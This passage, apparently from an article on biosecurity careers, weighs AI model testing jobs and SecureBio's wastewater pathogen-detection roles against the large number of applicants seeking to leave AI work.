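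Testing AI models can reduce biological risk. If tests show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, its developer can add safeguards before release. Engineers who run the tests also save biologists time. But a count of biosecurity vacancies that includes these testing jobs will overstate the opportunities for people who want to leave the AI job market.

SecureBio's detection jobs are less tied to AI. The Effective Altruism board lists the pipelines post under biosecurity alone, and a system that finds new pathogens in wastewater would be useful whether or not AI had helped to create them. The work still has some connection to the AI industry, because the OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio a grant for it. Detection is also outside the areas of biosecurity that Coefficient Giving most wants to fund.

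The small number of jobs is a larger problem for applicants. The table lists five software jobs at SecureBio, while MATS alone made no offer to 2,077 applicants in summer 2026. If one in a hundred of those applicants had the right experience, SecureBio would have about four candidates for each job. That might be enough to fill all five, but 2,072 people would still be looking for a place.
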